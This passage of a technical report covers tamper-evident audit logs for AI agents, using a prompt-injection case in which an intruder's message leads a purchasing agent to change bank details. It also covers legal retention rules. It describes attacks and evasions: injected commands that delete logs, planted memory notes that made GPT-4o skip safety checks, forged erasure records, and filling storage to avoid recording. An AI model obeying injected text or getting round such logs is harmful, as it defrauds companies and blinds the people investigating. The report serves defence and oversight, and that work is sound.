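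Each record needs to refer by hash only to the new item and to the previous record's context. That takes two 32-byte hashes per call, or about 13 KB in total. A third hash, covering the complete request, adds about 6 KB and lets investigators check that they have rebuilt the request exactly. If every record instead listed the hashes of everything in its context, there would be 20,100 references, taking up about 640 KB, or three times as much as the text.

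Balakrishnan and colleagues also log only what each call adds. One of their harnesses starts with about 70 KB of standing instructions. A 30-second test task added 80 KB to the log, and most of that was these instructions. Saving them again with each of 200 calls would take another 14 MB.

If the harness compacts the context, the next record needs a new list of the context's contents, including the summary. The original items must stay in storage. Keeping only one copy of each item also makes a loss more serious. If the third item were lost, nobody could fully rebuild 198 of the 200 requests. The company should therefore keep a second copy elsewhere.

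### Recording before acting

The recorder should store each input when it arrives and each intended action before it runs. If it waited for the result, a crash at 10:04 could leave the supplier's bank details changed with no record of the tool call. The action could also delete the log, leaving the recorder nowhere to write its entry afterwards. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which is unrelated to the relay system of the same name, gives the example of an injected database command that deletes the audit log.

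Databases have long recorded changes before making them so that they can recover from a crash. LogAct likewise prevents an agent's action from running until the log holds a durable copy of the intention and any approvals the company requires. L3M also stores its records before it starts a tool or sends a request to the model. A crash can still leave the log with an intention but no result. The investigator then knows that the agent was about to change the bank details, but has to check the accounting system to find out whether it did.

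Sharif gives another reason for this order. A company may need to show that it checked an action before allowing it, and a record written afterwards cannot prove that. The draft therefore requires each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, it calls for a record before every payment or other change to an outside system, and a second record of the result.

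### When recording fails

Suppose the log's storage fills up at 10:03. The company can have the agent stop, or let it continue and raise an alarm. If the agent stops, it takes no unrecorded actions, but an attacker can halt the company's purchasing by filling the storage. If it continues, an attacker can fill the storage first and then give the agent instructions that aren't recorded.

The right choice depends on the action. An agent should stop before it makes a payment, changes bank details, deletes data or emails someone outside the company, because these are hard to undo. It can go on reading and drafting while the harness saves its records locally and the alarm goes out. L3M makes a similar distinction for a different purpose, letting agents take reversible or tightly limited actions without review. For a few agents, such as one that keeps a cooling system running, stopping could be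 more dangerous than a gap in the log. A person should decide in advance which actions those agents may take without a record.

Existing designs handle failures differently. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes a log of completed safety checks and requires the agent to repeat a check if the log fails verification. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue when it cannot reach the blockchain where it publishes its fingerprints. It still writes local records, but an intruder has more time to alter them unnoticed.

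Sharif requires a record of the gap once the agent resumes, and an alert within an hour if the chain of a high-risk system breaks. An hour might be soon enough to stop a payment due the next day, but not to stop an email. Another machine should raise the alarm when the recorder's regular signals stop, because a crashed recorder can't report its own failure.

### Recording edits and deletions

When the intruder deletes the message at 10:06, the recorder should add a record of the deletion and leave the 10:03 record unchanged. The new record should include the message's number, the time and the account that deleted it, if the messaging service reports these. If the service does not report deletions, the recorder can check later whether the messages that led to important actions still exist. L3M similarly logs when someone takes an agent back to an earlier turn. The later messages leave the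 model's context but stay in the log.

A company may have to erase text from its log, for example to comply with privacy law. Sharif's draft replaces the erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's place in the chain. The changed content means the next record's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also contains the original record's hash, and verifiers accept the break.

An intruder could exploit this to pass off the removal of the 10:03 message as a routine erasure. The draft does not require a new signature on the tombstone, and anyone who can edit the log can copy the original hash from the next record. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by keeping the text separate from the chained records. The company can destroy the text, or the key that decrypts it, without altering the chain, and should then add a signed record of who authorised the erasure.

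### Tests of three systems

| System | What it records | How the researchers tested it | Median time for recording or checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (September 2026) | Eight fields for each action, in a hash chain with published fingerprints | Simulated runs of up to 10,000 events, plus 38 events from real coding runs | 0.048 milliseconds per event, against 0.020 for a plain log |
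| AEGIS (March 2026) | Tool calls, and whether it allowed, blocked or held them | 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls | 8.3 milliseconds per call |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory (August 2026) | Safety checks that actually ran | Three simulated tasks with three models | 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries, 150 with 100,000 |

The paper on Proof-of-Execution Memory gives one figure for each log size, without stating whether it is a median. All these delays are short compared with a model call, which took about 1.2 seconds in Rahman and Kim's tests. Agent Flight Recorder also needs little storage, at 512 bytes per event compared with 272 for the plain log.

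Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered records at ten points in a log and created conflicting versions of it. Agent Flight Recorder detected every change. The researchers also planted incidents and searched for them. A keyword search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant match. Because the researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, the benefit would probably be smaller for real investigators.

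Agent Flight Recorder can't detect an action that never reached it. Long gaps between published fingerprints could also be a problem. The researchers estimate that publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. But the purchasing agent produced only five records between 09:15 and 10:04, and at that rate a batch of 100 would take about 16 hours to fill. A company whose agent produces few records should close batches after a fixed time instead.

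AEGIS holds each tool call, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns, checks it against the company's rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it stopped all 48 attacks, which they had chosen from known types, and wrongly flagged six of the 500 harmless calls. An ordinary-looking change of bank details would probably match none of the patterns, so the purchasing company would need its own rule to send such changes to a person. AEGIS also misses calls that do not go through the client software it modifies.

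AEGIS's log also has a gap, because the hash in the published code covers the tool call, the time and some identifiers, but not the decision or the reviewer. Someone could change "blocked" to "allowed" and the hash chain would still pass verification.

Proof-of-Execution Memory protects against false notes in an agent's memory. If an attacker plants a note that someone has already phoned a supplier to confirm its new details, the agent may skip the call. In Rahman and Kim's tests, subtly worded notes of this kind made GPT-4o skip a safety check in 295 of 300 trials. No attack succeeded with their system, which lets an agent skip a check only if a protected log shows that the check took place. This result follows almost directly from the design, because ordinary code overrides the model whenever the log has no matching entry.

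The system covers only the decisions that a developer has connected to it, and its entries never expire. If somebody phoned the supplier in March, the agent could skip the call in December, and could do so even for a different account if the entry doesn't specify the account number. The log doesn't record inputs, so it could show that nobody made the phone call, but not which message led the agent to skip it.

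### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Logs from different agents would be easier to investigate if they shared a format, and Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is a proposed one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an adopted standard. The IETF's page lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission. The second version, from August, expires on 19 February 2027.

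The draft requires more detail about actions than about inputs. Each record must identify the agent, session, time, type of action and outcome, but a hash of the input is optional and there is no specific field for the input's sender. The records may not contain raw inputs or outputs. A company can store that text in a separate system, but it doesn't have to.

If the purchasing company kept only hashes, its investigators could not read the intruder's message. Hashing also does not reliably protect privacy. Someone who knows the rest of a tool call could recover an eight-digit account number from the hash by trying all 100 million possibilities, which would take an ordinary computer minutes or less. Sharif's statement that nobody can reverse such a hash is true in general, but not in a case like this.

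The draft's own example also has a gap. Before a £500 payment, the recorder logs the approval and the amount, but not the payee or a hash of the payment details. It logs the hash only after the payment, so nobody could tell from the log whether the payee had been changed between the two entries.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a competing draft that expired in September, has the opposite problem. Its log includes the agent's inputs and outputs, with passwords removed, but each entry's hash does not cover this text. An intruder could rewrite the 10:03 message in the log and the check would still pass, although according to the draft it detects a change to any field. A format for investigating prompt injection needs to keep the text and include it in the hash.

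### A deletion drill

The simplest way to find out whether a company's records are good enough is to delete a message and see whether investigators can recover it. The company can use a harmless message and a test supplier:

1. One person writes a message asking the agent to add an unusual word to the test supplier's notes, and gives a sealed copy to someone outside the investigation.
2. That person posts the message in the shared channel, waits for the agent to act and deletes it.
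3. The investigators learn only that the supplier's notes have changed. They have a fixed time to find the exact message, the account that posted it, the times of posting, reading and deletion, and the resulting tool call.
4. They mark each finding as established, likely or unsupported, and then compare it with the sealed copy.

In a drill, one person should plant the message and another should write the searches. The Agent Flight Recorder tests did not separate these roles. Everyone responsible for the agent should agree to the drill beforehand, and someone should check the agent's memory afterwards for anything the message left there.

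One successful drill shows only that the records worked once, under favourable conditions. The company should repeat the drill with an edited message, with an agent that has compacted its context, and after a delay of several days, when short-lived logs will have expired. It should also run the drill without the harness's transcript, because a real intruder may have deleted that too.

A partial failure can show what to fix. If the investigators find the tool call but not the message, the company is probably recording actions without inputs. If they find a hash but no text, the company needs to keep copies of the messages. If they find the text but can't tell who posted it, the recorder should also save the sender's account and the message number.

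## How long to keep agent logs, and what the law requires

A log that contains the intruder's 10:03 message also contains supplier contracts, staff emails and any password that a tool read. An intruder who steals the log gets data they would otherwise have to steal from several systems. The company can reduce this risk by deleting text early, but it may then have nothing to examine when it discovers an attack.

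### Encrypting the text and destroying the key

A company can keep the proof that a record is unchanged for longer than it keeps the text. Agent Flight Recorder makes this possible by storing text apart from its chained records. For the purchasing agent, a more detailed design might work like this:

1. When an input *m* arrives, the recorder generates a random 32-byte value *n* and a new encryption key *K*.
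2. It calculates a fingerprint, *c* = *H*(*n* ‖ *m*), and adds it to the permanent chain with the time and a random item number.
3. It encrypts *n*, *m* and the sender's details with *K* and saves the result in a separate store.
4. It sends *K* to a key service on another machine, with different administrators.
5. When deletion is due, the key service destroys *K*, and the recorder adds a signed entry to the chain giving the date and the reason.

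Until the last step, an investigator can decrypt the item, recalculate *c* and confirm that nobody has changed the text. Afterwards the text is unreadable, but the chain still passes verification.

If each item is encrypted with its own key, the company can erase one email by destroying its key, without losing the rest of that day's records. A million keys take up only 32 MB. This method also works with write-once storage, because a copy that nobody can erase becomes unreadable when its key is gone. The company must keep the keys out of such storage and out of long-term backups. It should still delete the encrypted text wherever it can, in case someone later breaks the encryption or finds a stray copy of a key. Destroying a key does not affect readable copies elsewhere, such as in a search index, an investigator's spreadsheet or a note in the agent's memory.

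Most staff need only the chain. An investigator should have to state a reason and get a second person's approval before reading an item, and the key service should log every use of a key. Investigators rarely need an actual password, so the harness can replace known credentials with a visible label before the recorder stores the text. The label shows that the stored text differs from what the model received.

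An intruder who could order key destruction might also use it to hide an attack, making months of evidence unreadable in seconds. The key service should require two people to approve the destruction of a key, and a waiting period before it takes effect. Amazon's key service, for example, enforces a wait of 7 to 30 days. A wait closer to 7 days makes it easier to comply with the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, which normally gives a company one month to answer a request for erasure.

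### Can a fingerprint still be personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A plain hash of a short text, such as an eight-digit account number, can meet this definition because someone can recover the text by guessing. The random value *n* prevents this because anyone without it would have to guess both the account number and *n*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The recorder needs to protect every other hash of the text in the same way, including any it uses as a file name.

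As long as the company has the key, it can match the fingerprint to the text, so it should treat the fingerprint as personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the person. On that reasoning, a witness that receives only the log's root hash probably holds no personal data.

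Once the company has destroyed the key, the fingerprint alone is probably no longer personal data either, but the rest of the record may be. An entry that names the colleague's account is personal data, and even a time alone could identify someone if the staff rota shows that only one person was working at 10:03. The design therefore encrypts the sender's details, and the company should review from time to time whether it still needs the "permanent" chain. The GDPR does not define erasure, so the company also can't be certain that a regulator would accept destroying the key without deleting the encrypted text.

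But once *n* is gone, investigators can no longer authenticate a backup copy of the 10:03 message, which an ordinary hash chain would let them do.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second is AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The purchasing agent probably belongs to neither group, but an agent that screens job applicants would normally belong to the first.

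| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system | The same as Article 19 |

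None of these duties applies yet. Those for the first group were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards showing companies how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published.

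If a company lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies update agents often, so how long this exemption lasts depends on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The Act does not expressly require tamper-evident logs or full prompts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. It mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and then only the input that led to a match. A log might therefore comply if it recorded that a screening agent had opened a CV but not the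 hidden instruction the agent read there.

Article 12 arguably requires logs to include the text of inputs, because a log without it can't be used to identify a risk that comes from that text. That is a reasonable reading for an agent that handles strangers' documents. But the article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which can be read in many ways, and the missing standards may settle the question. It is also unclear whether logs must be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention their logs. Sharif's draft would require a record before every payment, which goes beyond the Act's wording.

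The retention duty covers only the logs under an organisation's control, according to both Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the vendor of the screening agent keeps all the logs, the employer using it does not have to obtain copies, although it would be wise to. A company that builds its own high-risk agent on a model provider's service can't rely on that provider's 30-day records to meet its own six-month duty.

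Microsoft's audit log keeps Copilot entries for 180 days by default, which is slightly too short for a company that must keep logs for six months. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so the company should set retention to at least 185 days.

### Data minimisation and erasure

The GDPR, by contrast, lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask the company to erase their data.

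The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 amendments also restate that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from provisions on correcting bias and on supervised testing. The GDPR, in turn, lets a company refuse to erase data that a legal obligation requires it to keep.

The most workable reading is probably to treat the event record and the full text separately. An employer could refuse to erase the entry showing when its screening agent assessed an applicant, because Article 26 requires it to keep that entry. If the system's required logs don't include the whole conversation, the employer would need a ground other than Article 26 to keep it, such as a legitimate interest in investigating attacks, and should write down why less text or a shorter period would not be enough. The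 possibility that CVs might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep every applicant's for years. If an attack leads to a dispute, the GDPR's exception for legal claims can justify keeping the relevant text for longer.

The purchasing company has no duty under Article 26, so it must justify its whole log this way. It has the strongest case for keeping the inputs that preceded a payment or a change of bank details.

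### What model providers keep

Model providers usually delete business customers' text fairly quickly. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives its standard retention periods. The entries below for Anthropic and Microsoft also describe 2025 rules, so a company should check its current contract.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted business chats | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days | In Microsoft 365 Copilot, usually removed within days, unless a retention policy or legal hold keeps them |
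| Requests from customers' own software | Removed from logs after 30 days | Removed within 30 days | On Azure, kept for up to 30 days to detect abuse |
| Zero-retention contracts | No logging of inputs or outputs | No storage after the reply, except to comply with the law or combat misuse | Approved Azure customers can turn off storage for abuse checks |
| Tools for customers | Retention settings and a compliance interface for enterprise customers | Data export; retention settings and a compliance interface for enterprise customers | Search, export and legal hold through Microsoft Purview |

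All three may keep data for longer when the law requires it. In 2025 Anthropic could also keep text for up to two years if its systems flagged a breach of its usage policy. It might therefore keep a prompt injection that triggered such a flag for longer than the ordinary conversations around it, although a customer couldn't count on getting a copy.

A zero-retention contract protects business secrets, but it also means the provider keeps no record that could expose a relay's changes. Companies with such contracts therefore have more reason to run their own model gateway.

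A legal hold suspends deletion of selected data, so it has to start while the data still exists. Microsoft's tools can apply a hold to a conversation where it is stored. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance interfaces let enterprise customers copy conversations into their own legal discovery systems, but this can substitute for a hold only if the customer copies a conversation before it is deleted.

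### The OpenAI preservation order

A court can also stop a provider from deleting logs. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

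The order covered many people who had not used ChatGPT to read the news. It included temporary chats and the output of paying customers' software, as Willison (2025) points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI listed the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT as affected, so a small business on a Team plan was covered. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or requests made under zero-retention contracts, for which OpenAI stored no data.

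OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The two sides then reached an agreement, which Wang approved on 9 October 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to listed website domains, wherever their users were.

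OpenAI says the remaining material is limited data from April to September 2025. It may start in April because chats that users had deleted up to 30 days before the order were still on OpenAI's systems. A chat deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist, even though it disappeared from the user's account immediately and OpenAI would normally have destroyed it by July.

The retained data might not help the victim of an attack, because OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open it, and only to meet legal obligations. A company that lost a conversation in June 2025 could ask its lawyers whether a court might order OpenAI to release it, but could not retrieve it through an ordinary support request.

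The dispute over deleted logs continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Their lawyer accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The accusation includes deleting ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the court had still not ruled on the main copyright questions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The October 2025 agreement gives no date on which OpenAI may delete the older data.

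Companies that run agents can face the same kind of accusation. US courts expect a party to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it anticipates a lawsuit, and can penalize it for losing irreplaceable records. An automatic deletion schedule is a poor defence if the company knew about the dispute and left the schedule running.

### An intrusion found after 45 days

Suppose the intruder posts the message on 1 March and the agent changes the supplier's bank details a minute or two later. The company pays the supplier's next invoice at the end of the month, and on 15 April the supplier asks where the money is. The company uses the encrypted design, and nobody has placed a legal hold.

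| On 15 April | With 30-day retention | With 180-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the message | Unreadable since 31 March | Readable until 28 August |
| Permanent chain | An input at 10:03, and a later entry for the destruction of its key | An input at 10:03 |
| Model provider's copy, if it kept one for 30 days | Gone | Gone |
| Time left to place a hold | None; it is 15 days too late | 135 days |

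With 30-day retention, the investigators could show that the agent received a message at 10:03 and that the company deleted the text on schedule, so they need not suspect the intruder of removing it. They could not show what the message contained, but they could read everything from 16 March onwards, which might include later messages from the same intruder. With 180-day retention, they could read the original message and link its account number to the change.

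Keeping inputs for 180 days instead of 30 leaves six times as much readable text for a thief who steals both the store and the keys. As a compromise, a company could keep most inputs for 30 days, but keep an input for 180 days if it was in the agent's context when the agent made a payment, changed bank details or sent data outside the company. Inputs that led the agent to write a memory note should be kept at least as long as the note. Otherwise, an intruder could plant a false note in March that the agent acts on in May, after the company has deleted the message that caused the agent to write it.

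Even 180 days is too short if the investigation or a lawsuit lasts longer. So the company should suspend key destruction for the affected agent on 15 April, before anyone reads the logs, and narrow the hold to the relevant items once it has identified them.
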